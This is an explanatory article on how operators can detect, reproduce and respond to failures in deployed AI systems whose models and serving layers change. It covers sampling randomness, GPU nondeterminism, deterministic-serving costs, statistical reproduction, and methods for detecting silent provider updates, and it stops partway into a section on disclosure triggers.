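# Incident response and prevention for AI systems whose models keep changing

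## What are prevention and incident response when the AI model keeps changing?

Companies use AI models to answer customers, write code and sort documents, and these systems sometimes fail. Prevention is the work done before release to avoid failures, and incident response is the work done afterwards to deal with them. Both are harder when the model or the software around it changes during use.

For example, a customer asks a shoe shop's chatbot how long she has to return a pair of boots. The chatbot answers 14 days, but the shop allows 30, and she complains. An engineer asks the chatbot the same question three times and gets 30 days each time. The customer may have misread the answer, the chatbot may give a wrong answer now and then, or somebody may have changed part of the system between her question and his. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and he can't tell from three correct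 answers which one is true.

The shop is the operator, the organisation that runs an AI product for its users. It probably rents the model from a provider, a company that trains models or serves them to others. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or behaves in a way that needs urgent correction, though laws define the word more narrowly. A wrong answer about boots might not qualify if one customer received it, but probably would if ten thousand did.

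Prevention means testing and restricting a system before it does harm. A shop might ask its chatbot a thousand questions about returns before launch, or block it from issuing refunds. Incident response means detecting, containing, correcting and learning from failures. Containing a failure means stopping the harm from spreading, which an operator can often do before anyone knows the cause, for instance by switching the chatbot off.

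Computer security has separated prevention from response for years. Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), sorts the work into six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect help an organisation prevent some incidents and prepare for the rest, while Detect, Respond and Recover deal with the incidents that still happen. Its definition of an incident centres on threats to information systems and breaches of security rules, so a chatbot that misstates a returns policy without being attacked hardly fits. *AI incident response plans*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, covers inaccurate and biased outputs as well as attacks. It adapts the six traditional stages of a security response (preparation, identification, containment,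 eradication, recovery and lessons learned) to AI. "Eradication" there means taking the faulty system out of operation until reviews confirm that it will not repeat the harm.

### The repair sequence

Engineers follow a settled routine to repair ordinary software: they detect the failure, reproduce it, isolate its cause, fix the cause and test the fix. *Tracking Problems*, by the software researcher Zeller, gives nearly the same sequence for a vendor who receives a complaint, and ends with delivering the fix to the user.

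Reproducing a failure means making it happen again on purpose. In *Reproducing Problems*, Zeller calls this one of the toughest problems in debugging, because the engineer has to recreate both the environment in which the program failed and the steps that led to the failure. For the boots question, the environment includes the exact version of everything that ran that afternoon, and the steps include whatever the customer typed before she asked about returns.

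Isolation depends on reproduction most directly. Ko's *Debugging* describes a program that should print the vowels in "abcdefg" but prints only "a". The engineer cuts the input down, runs the program again, and finds that "ae" alone produces the same failure, so the consonants do not matter. Each cut requires another run, and each run is informative only if the failure reliably comes back. The same is true of delta debugging, in which the engineer narrows down the differences between a run that fails and one that succeeds.

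Testing the fix also depends on reproducing the failure. According to Embedded Artistry's *Debugging*, a fix works if the program always fails without it and never fails with it. The shoe shop's engineer can't apply this test because he saw correct answers before he repaired anything, so a correct answer afterwards is no evidence that the repair worked.

An operator can detect a failure without reproducing it, since a complaint is enough. Fixing the failure partly depends on reproducing it. An engineer can always try an edit on a hunch, but the lecture slides *Fixing the Defect* advise waiting for a theory of how the failure came about. They also allow workarounds, marked as temporary, where a true correction is impossible. An operator that rents its model often cannot make a true correction because it cannot edit the model itself.

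Engineers also fail to reproduce some bugs in ordinary programs, though less often. *Why are Some Bugs Non-Reproducible?* (Rahman, Khomh and Castelluccio, 2021) cites an earlier estimate that engineers cannot reproduce about 17% of reported bugs, which many bug trackers label "works for me". The paper examines 576 such reports from the Firefox browser and the programming tool Eclipse, and identifies 11 factors behind them, including missing information, intermittent bugs, bugs in third-party components, and bugs that had already disappeared in a newer release. Thirteen professional developers said they close such reports or ask the reporter for more detail. An AI product built on a rented model depends on a third-party component whose results vary from run to run by design.

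### What a deployed AI system consists of

Several layers of software and data produced the answer about boots, though users call the whole system "the AI." Different people maintain the layers, and any one can change while the others stay the same.

| Layer | What it does | Who usually changes it | How a change could turn 30 days into 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers, set in training, from which the model computes its output | Provider | A newly trained version handles the shop's wording less well |
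| System prompt | Standing instructions that precede the user's request | Operator | An editor deletes the line about checking the returns page |
| Safety filters | Software that screens requests and answers | Provider or operator | A stricter filter wrongly removes the returns page from the model's input |
| Retrieved documents | Text that a search step finds and adds to the request | Operator | The search ranks an old returns page first |
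| Tools | Outside software that the model can call, such as an order database | Operator or a third party | The database reports the wrong type of purchase |
| Routing | Software that chooses which model handles a request | Provider or operator | At a busy hour the request goes to a smaller model |
| Serving software | The programs that run the model on its hardware | Provider or hosting company | A new version rounds its arithmetic differently and tips a close choice between two words |

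The software that supplies the model with its instructions, memory and tools also has a collective name, the harness.

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort changes to deployed systems in a similar way. Their model layer covers the weights, including versions that a provider has compressed to run more cheaply. Their system layer covers most of the rest of the table. They add a surface layer because a provider's own chatbot and its API (the interface through which other companies' software calls the model) can behave differently under the same product name. An undisclosed change that materially affects what users see counts as a silent update in their terms, even if the weights stay the same.

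Providers' own documents confirm that the layers change separately. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says that the weights behind a model name stay fixed, but that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change and occasionally alter the model's behaviour slightly. OpenAI's *Changelog* records a fix on 25 September 2026 to how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna encoded images. The fix improved results on visual tasks without a change in model names, and OpenAI recommended that customers who send images rerun their tests. Tools can change even faster. Since 30 October 2026, developers using OpenAI's service for agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) have been able to replace the list of tools mid-session, so two steps of one task may have different tools available.

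### How a language model picks its next token

Even if every layer in the table stayed the same, the engineer could still get a different answer than the customer did, because most language models produce text partly by chance.

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. For each position the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

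probability of a token = exp(score ÷ T) ÷ the sum of exp(score ÷ T) over all tokens

The serving software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next position. The temperature, T, controls how much the draw favours the tokens with the highest scores.

Suppose the chatbot has written "You can return them within" and the next token is the number. "30" has a score of 5, "14" has a score of 2, and nothing else has a realistic chance. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 95% for "30" and 5% for "14". At 0.5, the chatbot gives the wrong number, "14", in about one answer in 400. At 2, it does so in 18% of answers. An engineer who asks three times at a temperature of 1 will see three correct answers about 86% of the time, even though roughly one customer in 21 gets the wrong number.

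An early sampled token also affects the ones after it. Once "14" is in the text, the model computes every later token based partly on it, so the next sentence may well explain the 14-day policy in detail and without hedging.

At a temperature of 0, the software takes the token with the highest score. Some services also accept a seed, a number that starts the random draws from the same point each time. Neither setting guarantees an identical answer, because small numerical differences in the serving software can still change the result. Abraham and Bucknall point out that such controls only reduce variation within one fixed version of a model and do not keep that version in service. Not every customer can use them. For example, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does not accept a custom temperature.

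### Snapshots, aliases and three kinds of change

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, with an identifier that should always refer to the same weights. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot. Their names can look alike. Anthropic treats "claude-sonnet-4-6" as a snapshot, while "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the latest dated version of that model. Google's "gemini-flash-latest" is also an alias, and Google promises two weeks' notice by email before switching the model behind it. Google says its "stable" names "usually don't change", which is a weaker promise than Anthropic's. OpenAI moved its alias "chat-latest" to a new snapshot three times between August and November 2026. A family name such as "GPT-5" is even less specific, because it covers a whole product line.

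With these terms it is possible to separate three situations that people tend to lump together when they complain that a model "keeps changing".

**A fixed snapshot can give varying outputs.** The weights don't change, but the answers differ because of random draws, numerical effects or changes in the other layers. The engineer at the shoe shop still has access to the weights that produced the wrong answer, so he can ask the question five hundred times and count how often the wrong answer appears.

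In **periodic replacement**, the provider trains a new version, tests it and replaces the old one with it. The weights do not change between replacements. The new version may have a new name or keep the old one. The alias "deepseek-chat" stayed the same through ten documented releases in nineteen months, according to Abraham and Bucknall. A new version may be better on average but worse at a particular task, which engineers call a regression. Engineers may still be able to query the old version, but only for a while. OpenAI moves its models from "active" to "deprecated", when customers can still use them but a shutdown date is set, and then to "shutdown", when the standard API rejects requests for them.

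**Continual retraining from live use** means that the system adjusts its own weights as people use it, perhaps every hour. Software that ranks advertisements or videos often works this way because tastes shift quickly. After a failure, the weights that produced it are lost unless somebody saved a copy, and users' behaviour can cause the next failure. Reliable Machine Learning's *Incident Response* identifies the close tie to real-world situations and user behaviour as the main difference between incidents in machine-learning systems and other outages.

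Chatbots built on large language models mostly belong to the first two groups. Providers do train models on deployment data, but one that collects conversations in spring and trains a new snapshot on them in summer is replacing its model periodically. A chatbot can also remember a customer's shoe size without any change to its weights, because the harness can store the size as a note and add it to her next request.

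### Canary releases and rollbacks

Operators of ordinary software have two standard ways to limit the damage from a bad change, and both apply to AI with some conditions. They exist because changes are a leading cause of incidents. Google's *Canarying Releases* reports that new program versions and configurations trigger most of the company's incidents.

In a canary release, the operator applies a change to a small share of traffic and keeps the rest on the old version as a control. In an example from Google's engineers, a faulty release fails 20% of the requests it handles, so limiting it to 5% of traffic reduces the overall failure rate from 20% to 1%. Errors at that rate barely show on a graph of all traffic, so the operator has to compare the error rates of the two versions. The canary also has to run long enough, and on varied enough requests, to be representative. It prevents the fault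 from reaching 95% of traffic, but the other 5% is still exposed.

A rollback returns a system to an earlier version. The operator can do this without knowing the cause of a failure or reproducing it, but only if the earlier version still exists and the operator can access it. The shoe shop can restore last week's system prompt in minutes if it kept a copy. If the provider has moved an alias to a new snapshot, the shop can return to the old weights only by naming the old snapshot, and only before its shutdown date. It cannot restore the provider's previous router or safety classifier. The operator of a continually retrained system can roll it back only if they saved the earlier weights, and restoring them also discards anything useful the system has learned since.

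## Why can the same request fail once and then succeed?

The engineer can ask the shoe shop's model the same question about the boots as the customer did and get a different answer, even if nobody has changed the weights, the system prompt or the serving software in between.

The usual reason is deliberate random sampling, which produces "14" about once in 21 answers. Operators accept this randomness because it has benefits. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which always taking the most probable token led to dull, repetitive text, and other work in which models solved more maths problems when researchers sampled several attempts and chose the answer by vote.

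A temperature of 0 removes the random draw, but the answers often still differ because the scores change slightly from one run to the next.

### From a busy server to a different answer

A model computes its scores by adding up long lists of numbers, and a computer keeps only a limited number of digits for each. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it first gets 1,004 and rounds it to 1,000. The other two 4s disappear in the same way, and the total is 1,000. If it adds the numbers in pairs instead, the first pair still comes to 1,000, but the second comes to 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010, which is closer to the true sum of 1,012. Real computers work in binary with more digits, but they have the same problem. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, includes a list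 of eight numbers that gave 102 different totals when a program added them in shuffled orders.

The order of addition depends on how busy the server is. A GPU, the type of processor that runs most language models, is most efficient when it processes many requests at once, so the server groups requests into a batch. Requests join and leave the batch between tokens, and its size rises and falls with the load.

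GPU routines called kernels split the additions among the processor's cores in a way that suits the size of the batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four numbers and two cores. When a request arrives alone, the kernel gives each core two numbers and then adds the subtotals, so that neither core stands idle. When four requests arrive together, there is enough work for both cores, so each adds up whole requests from left to right. With the numbers above, the quiet server gets 1,010 and the busy server gets 1,000. Other customers' requests affect the result only by changing the order of the additions.

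Parallel work alone does not cause the variation, although many engineers thought it did because the cores finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. According to the lab, a server that received exactly the same set of requests twice would give the same outputs twice, but a customer can't control what other customers send.

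This account doesn't cover every case. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (*BlockLock*, 2026) ran the same request repeatedly on an Nvidia H100 with nothing else in the batch, and the output still varied until they switched off a particular library routine. Faults can also cause variation. In 2025, a compiler bug made some of Anthropic's servers occasionally drop the most probable token.

Most rounding differences have no effect on the text. In the boots example, "30" scores 5 and "14" scores 2, a gap too wide for rounding to close. Rounding can change the text when the top scores are nearly tied. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary between runs. They ran prompts 50 times in each setting, on four types of GPU, alongside other randomly chosen prompts. About 90% of the token probabilities they tracked moved by less than 0.01%.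 Probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly moved, while those between roughly 0.2 and 0.8 moved noticeably.

Rounding changes all the scores by similar amounts, but the formula that turns scores into probabilities means that the same change affects the probabilities more when two candidates have equal scores. With two candidates, a shift of 0.125 in the gap between their scores can change a probability from 50% to 53%, but one of 95.3% only to 94.7%.

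In one of Qi and colleagues' runs, a token's score at the 280th step fell from 24.625 to 24.5, the next lower number that the model's 16-bit format can represent. Another token then had the highest score, and the rest of the text came out differently.

Once two answers to the same request differ by one token, the rest nearly always differs too. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) generated 512-token answers to 350 requests, first one at a time and then under load. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched to the end. But after a pair split, it seldom matched again for more than a token or two, because the model computes each new token from the text so far. Long answers are more likely to diverge than short ones because they contain more places where candidate tokens can be nearly tied.

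### The Thinking Machines experiment

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, the same prompt, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times at a temperature of 0, and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. The model produced 80 different completions, and the most common appeared only 78 times.

All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The 992 later split further.

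The lab then replaced the standard kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add each request's numbers in the same order at every batch size. A request's result therefore does not depend on how many other requests the server processes with it. With these kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical, which is strong evidence that changing batch sizes had caused the variation.

The experiment counted different texts, not errors. The answers first diverged over whether Feynman was born in Queens or New York City, and both are correct. Other tests come closer to measuring harm. Qi and colleagues report a study of 188 requests that required a model to call an outside function. In two of them, the call changed when the shape of the batch changed. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of hosted models in which the best and worst scores available from repeated runs on supposedly deterministic settings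 differed by up to 70%.

### What deterministic serving costs

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't change how they split the work to suit the batch size. A kernel that always splits the work does needless additions when the batch is large, and one that never splits it leaves cores idle when the batch is small. Thinking Machines Lab timed a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 requests for about 100 tokens each. The ordinary version of vLLM, a widely used serving program, took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved kernel for attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones, cut this to 42 seconds.

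LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes how the developers of SGLang, another serving program, built on the lab's kernels and reduced the slowdown further. They still recommend the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

Gond and colleagues object that the whole batch slows down even if only one customer needs a repeatable answer. In their test, SGLang generated 931 tokens a second for 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 required determinism, all of them had to use slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415. Their alternative, LLM-42, generates tokens at full speed, then recomputes them in fixed-size groups only for requests that require determinism. If a recomputed token differs from the original, the system discards everything after the last match and continues from there, so the customer sees only checked tokens.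 With one such request in 11, the rate was 911 tokens a second.

Another approach keeps the fast kernels but fixes the batch's shape. CoRun processes each prompt on its own, then generates the answers in a batch with a fixed number of places, filling empty ones with dummy tokens. BlockLock lets prompts share a batch but gives each a row of fixed width, so the lengths of the other prompts don't affect its result.

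| Method | Reported cost | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels in SGLang (LMSYS) | 34.35% slower on average, and between 24% and 46% depending on the workload | Every request in the batch pays; a third attention kernel was up to 55% slower |
| LLM-42 (Gond and colleagues) | Within 3% of normal speed when one request in 11 needs determinism | When every request needed it, the system recomputed up to 10.97% of tokens |
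| CoRun (Zhao and colleagues) | 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant kernels, though usually less than ordinary serving | Wasteful when few requests are active |
| BlockLock (Qi and colleagues) | 0.5% to 0.8% more delay in PyTorch and 5.4% to 6.9% in vLLM, with batches of four and short answers | The batch size must stay fixed; one code-editing workload took 43.5% longer |

These figures can't be ranked, since each team chose its own models, hardware and baseline. Batch-invariant kernels took about a third more time in LMSYS's tests but more than doubled the delay in Qi and colleagues' tests of vLLM. At the low end, *EigenAI* (2026) reports about 1.8% more delay for a system with a fixed set of software, but the developers measured this themselves. It seems safe to say that determinism slows systems down much less than it did in September 2025, and that the slowdown still depends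 heavily on the workload.

A setting labeled "deterministic" also doesn't guarantee identical results. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared raw scores bit by bit while varying the batch and other aspects of serving. On Llama 3.1-8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed every comparison. On Gemma3-4B, every deterministic configuration of vLLM and SGLang that they tried produced mismatches in every category of test. Many mismatches would never change a token, and Qin and colleagues do not call them bugs. Their own system passed all 5,488 comparisons, but it runs on a single GPU, and its guarantee holds only while the model, hardware and software stay the same.

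The shoe shop can't use any of these methods if it rents its model through an API, because only whoever runs the servers can choose the kernels and the batches.

### Does determinism hide failures?

Joshi and colleagues think the goal should be stable frequencies, not deterministic output, so that an answer that appears 5% of the time today also appears 5% of the time tomorrow. They argue that a language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and an engineer who looks at only one learns little about the rest. They report that models that seemed perfectly reliable on a standard wording often failed when the wording changed, and that dangerous answers appeared only when they sampled many times.

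The boots example supports part of this. If the engineer tests the chatbot at a temperature of 0 while customers use it at 1, he will see "30" however many times he runs the test, but one customer in 21 will still read "14".

But this is an objection to testing at a temperature of 0, which batch-invariant kernels do not require. SGLang's deterministic mode accepts a seed for each request at higher temperatures, where the same prompt and seed always give the same answer. The engineer can therefore try 1,000 seeds, count how many produce "14", and repeat any of those failures exactly while he looks for the cause. I think the objection is right about evaluation but mostly wrong about serving.

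Determinism does not make an answer correct. Qin and colleagues give the extreme case of a program that returns zero for every score and the same token every time, which is deterministic but useless. More realistically, a chatbot at a temperature of 0 might give the wrong number, "14", the highest score when a customer writes "send back" instead of "return". A deterministic server lets an engineer reproduce this failure immediately, but it also gives the wrong number to every customer who sends that exact request.

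### Agents and their surroundings

Even when a user repeats a request exactly, an agent rarely receives the same input twice. Each tool's result becomes part of what the model reads next, so a small difference outside the model can change everything the agent does afterward.

Suppose the shop asks an agent to find out why an order is late and to write to the customer. On Monday the courier's website lists the parcel at a depot, and on Tuesday it lists it as delivered. The warehouse database responds too slowly on Monday, so the agent estimates the dispatch date from the order date, but on Tuesday the database works. The agent may also send two queries at once and receive the results in a different order, which changes the text that the model reads. And if the agent issued a refund by mistake on Monday, it will find the order already refunded on Tuesday, so repeating the request will not recreate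 the conditions that led to the mistake.

Deterministic serving cannot remove these differences, because they arise before the model computes anything. To repeat Monday's run, the engineer needs the tool results the agent received that day.

Longer tasks are more likely to go differently when rerun. If each step independently has a 1% chance of going differently from the original run, a 20-step task has an 18% chance of differing in at least one step.

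### How many runs are enough?

Exact replay means running a recorded request again and getting the identical output. It requires a complete record and a deterministic system, and many operators have neither. Statistical reproduction means running a request many times to show that the failure recurs at a measurable rate. An operator can do this on an ordinary server, but it is hard to know how many runs to make.

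Suppose a failure has probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. One run succeeds with probability 1 − p, and n runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. In every other case the engineer sees the failure at least once:

chance of at least one failure in n runs = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs, 1,000 runs give only a 63% chance of seeing it. To find how many runs give a 95% chance, set the formula equal to 0.95 and solve for n:

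n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 failure at least once, an engineer needs to run the request 2,995 times, or about 3,000. The boots failure, at one in 21, requires 62 runs, but the engineer at the shoe shop made only three.

The same reasoning shows what he can conclude when nothing goes wrong. If n runs produce no failure, p could still be above zero, but a high value would make such a clean result unlikely. A common convention is to take as the upper limit the value of p at which a clean result would have a 5% chance:

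(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p ≈ 3 and the upper limit is about 3/n. After 500 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 60 wrong answers for every 10,000 customers. The approximation doesn't work for very small n, but the exact equation does, and it gives an upper limit of 63% after three correct answers.

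The formulas also apply after a repair. If the failure used to occur once in 21 runs, three clean runs are too few to suggest that the repair worked, but 62 are reasonable evidence that it did.

Both formulas assume that the runs are independent and that p is the same as it was for the customer, and either assumption can be wrong. If the engineer leaves out the earlier part of the customer's conversation, he is measuring the failure rate of a different request. If she wrote at the busiest hour and he tests at night, his batches will be smaller than hers, which may change p. On a deterministic server at a temperature of 0, 3,000 identical requests count as one observation, and he has to vary the wording to learn more.

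The other constraint is the time and setup that repeated runs require. A question about boots takes a second or two, so 3,000 runs are practical. If an agent task lasts an hour, 3,000 runs take 125 days of running time, and each run needs a fresh copy of every database the agent can alter.

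## How often do deployed models change without notice?

A failure rate measured today applies to last month's customers only if the model has not changed since. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) gave early evidence of how much an update can change a model's behavior. It compared answers to the same questions from the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, and found both large improvements and large declines.

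In one test, the models were told to reason step by step about whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Between the March and June versions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 called nearly all the numbers composite, and because half were prime, that answer would score about 50% regardless of the model's ability to identify primes. It also stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. Without the instruction to reason, GPT-4 scored 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June, so most of the fall came from the June version skipping the steps.

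The coding test shows how a change in format can look like a loss of ability. Chen and colleagues sent each model's answers to 50 easy programming problems straight to LeetCode, a website that runs submitted code and checks the results. The share of GPT-4's answers that passed fell from 52% to 10% between the March and June versions. The June version had wrapped its code in marks that a chat window uses for display, which kept the code from running. Once the researchers removed the extra text, the June version passed 70% of the problems, more than the March version, which still passed 52%.

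An operator whose software ran the model's code directly would still have lost about four-fifths of its working answers. A line of code to strip out the marks would have fixed this, but an operator who believed the model had become worse at programming might have spent weeks looking for a replacement.

Average scores can also hide changes in individual answers. GPT-4's score on a US medical licensing exam fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers were different. Random variation explains only part of such differences. On an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June, compared with 2.8% and 7.0% between two runs of the same version.

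These were two dated snapshots that OpenAI offered side by side, so the study shows how much an update can change, but not how often providers change a model under a fixed name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a more direct case. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API name, and the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed. The name was an alias, so OpenAI could point it to a new version.

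### Log-probability tracking

Two tests two months apart can't show when a model changed, and frequent benchmarks are expensive. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) proposed a much cheaper method.

A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a candidate token. Some APIs return log-probabilities for the 5 to 20 most likely candidates, which gives more information about the model than the text alone. If the shoe shop's chatbot became slightly more likely to answer "14", most customers would still see "30", but the log-probabilities would change immediately.

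The method has five steps:

1. Send the API the single letter "x" repeatedly, and each time ask for one token of output and its log-probabilities.
2. Do the same in a later period.
3. Average each candidate token's log-probability within each period. If a response omits a token, use the lowest value in that response, since the missing value cannot be higher.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average those differences over all the tokens. Call the result S.
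5. Pool the responses from both periods, split them at random into two equal groups, and calculate S again. Repeat this many times. If random splits rarely produce an S as large as the real one, the API has probably changed.

The reshuffling in the last step allows for the small numerical differences that a busy server produces even with a fixed model.

Suppose the only two candidates are "14" and "30", and the probability of "14" rises from 4.7% to 7.7%. The average log-probability of "14" rises from −3.06 to −2.56, and that of "30" falls from −0.05 to −0.08. S is the average size of these two changes, 0.50 and 0.03, or about 0.26. If only one random split in 1,000 gives 0.26 or more, the change is unlikely to be noise.

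Chauvin and colleagues compared the method with two existing ones on five open-weight models and 58 altered versions of each. They trained some versions further, deleted weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. The table below shows each method's AUC, which is the chance that it rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

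| Method | What it compares | AUC (95% interval) | Yearly cost of hourly sampling at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities of one token after "x" | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| MMLU-ALG | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| MET | The text of 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

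The intervals for the top two methods overlap, so tracking's gain in accuracy over the algebra questions is uncertain, but the difference in cost is clear. Tracking was also better at finding very small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in 1,000, while the algebra questions needed about one in 16 to be deleted and MET needed half. All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a light form of extra training that alters the weights much less than ordinary training.

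### Thirty-seven suspected changes

The low cost let Chauvin and colleagues monitor 189 endpoints (each one model as served by one provider) from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, at seven of the providers.

The 37 changes occurred over a combined 42.8 years of observation, an average of 0.86 per endpoint per year, or one every 14 months. Endpoints at Fireworks, a company that hosts other developers' models, changed 2.2 times a year on average, while 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no change in a combined 6.9 years. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes. Anyone can download such a model and keep a fixed copy, but a customer who rents one from a host has no assurance that it will stay the same.

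The true rate could be higher, because the researchers set a high threshold for counting a change and had no list of real changes to check their results against. They compared each day's responses with the previous day's, and counted a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. The shift of 0.26 in the boots example would not have counted. The rate also applies only to endpoints that return log-probabilities, which made up 23% of those the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers.

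No provider confirmed a specific change. The researchers wrote to some of them in June and July 2025 about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The figure of 37 is therefore a count of strong statistical alarms whose causes are mostly unknown.

A real change may also be harmless. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitored hosts of the open-weight model Kimi K2 by comparing samples of their answers over time. When the system flagged a change at the host Parasail in December 2025, Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed, which was presumably better for customers than an outage. In the log-probability study, one alarm came from an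 endpoint at the host Chutes where the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests a superficial change in how the software converts tokens into text.

Some endpoints vary so much that an operator can learn little from a single alarm. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues detected a change at the host DeepInfra almost every time they checked, but none at Moonshot, the company that created the model. An alarm is a good reason for an operator to rerun its own tests, but it does not identify which layer changed or show that answers got worse.

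### Detecting changes from text alone

Most endpoints don't expose their log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method for detecting changes in these endpoints that needs only the first token of each answer. It relies on border inputs, prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token.

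Near-ties make a low temperature useful. With two candidates, the formula for token probabilities reduces to:

probability of the first token = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−gap ÷ T))

The gap is the first token's score minus the second's. When the scores are tied, the gap is 0 and each token appears half the time. If a small update to the model raises the gap to 0.05, the first token's probability at a temperature of 1 rises only from 50% to 51%, which would take thousands of samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.01 it rises to 99.3%, and a handful of samples is enough. A prompt with a gap of 3 would not reveal the update, because the same token appears before and after it.

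To find border inputs, the operator sends many one-token prompts three times each at a temperature of 0 and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Exact ties between token scores are common in practice because computers round the scores and server load disturbs them, though in theory ties should almost never occur. The operator then samples five border inputs 50 times each for reference. Every later check needs only three samples of each. If a prompt used to give two tokens equally often and now gives only one, the model has probably changed.

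B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 on altered versions of nine models, at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The closest text-only alternative, a version of MET, reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, so B3IT covers many services that log-probability tracking can't. It fails when a model reasons before answering and the provider hides the reasoning, because the first token is then hidden too.

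The researchers also checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study. However, 23 days is a short period, the selection favoured cheap endpoints, and the two studies used different thresholds.

One of the eight changes was announced. On 29 January 2026, the host Together AI said in its changelog that it would send requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. An operator that did not read the changelog would have kept using the old name and received answers from the new model.

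### What providers disclose

The Silent Updates Scorecard, by Abraham and Bucknall, measures what companies tell the public about model changes. It scores nine providers that serve their own models on 29 main questions about matters such as version names, changelogs and retirement. It scores seven hosts, including AWS Bedrock and Azure OpenAI, on a shorter set. The nine providers earned 44.4% of the available points on average, with scores ranging from 21.6% for Meta to 62.9% for Cohere.

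Eight of the nine keep a changelog, but most use it for new models and prices. Only three or four record changes in the behaviour of an existing version. The paper's text gives four, but its count gives three.

Seven of the nine providers publish numerical safety results, but none of the nine offers a public way to confirm that the model behind its API is the one in its published safety evaluation. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for instance, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while API customers call a snapshot named "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report does not connect the names. Anthropic came closest because it names the snapshot it evaluated, but outsiders still can't check that the weights, system prompt and filters in service match the ones in the evaluation.

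It is technically feasible today to identify when a deployment has changed. The host Replicate labels each deployment with a hash, a code computed from the deployment's contents that changes whenever they do. Outsiders who want to test the models themselves may be barred by contract, since six of the nine providers have terms that prohibit benchmarking or restrict competing uses in ways that could cover it.

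One person scored every provider. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the providers independently, so nobody knows how often a second rater would have disagreed. This matters most for the totals and rankings, because they include judgement calls such as whether a clause about competing products amounts to a ban on benchmarking. The finding that no provider connects its API to its evaluations is more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples. The scorecard covers only public information, so a provider with a low score may still keep careful records internally.

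### Three triggers and a one-line edit

Laws and codes often require disclosure of "material" or "substantial" changes without defining those terms. Abraham and Bucknall instead propose three triggers, each with its own duty, but do not set exact thresholds.

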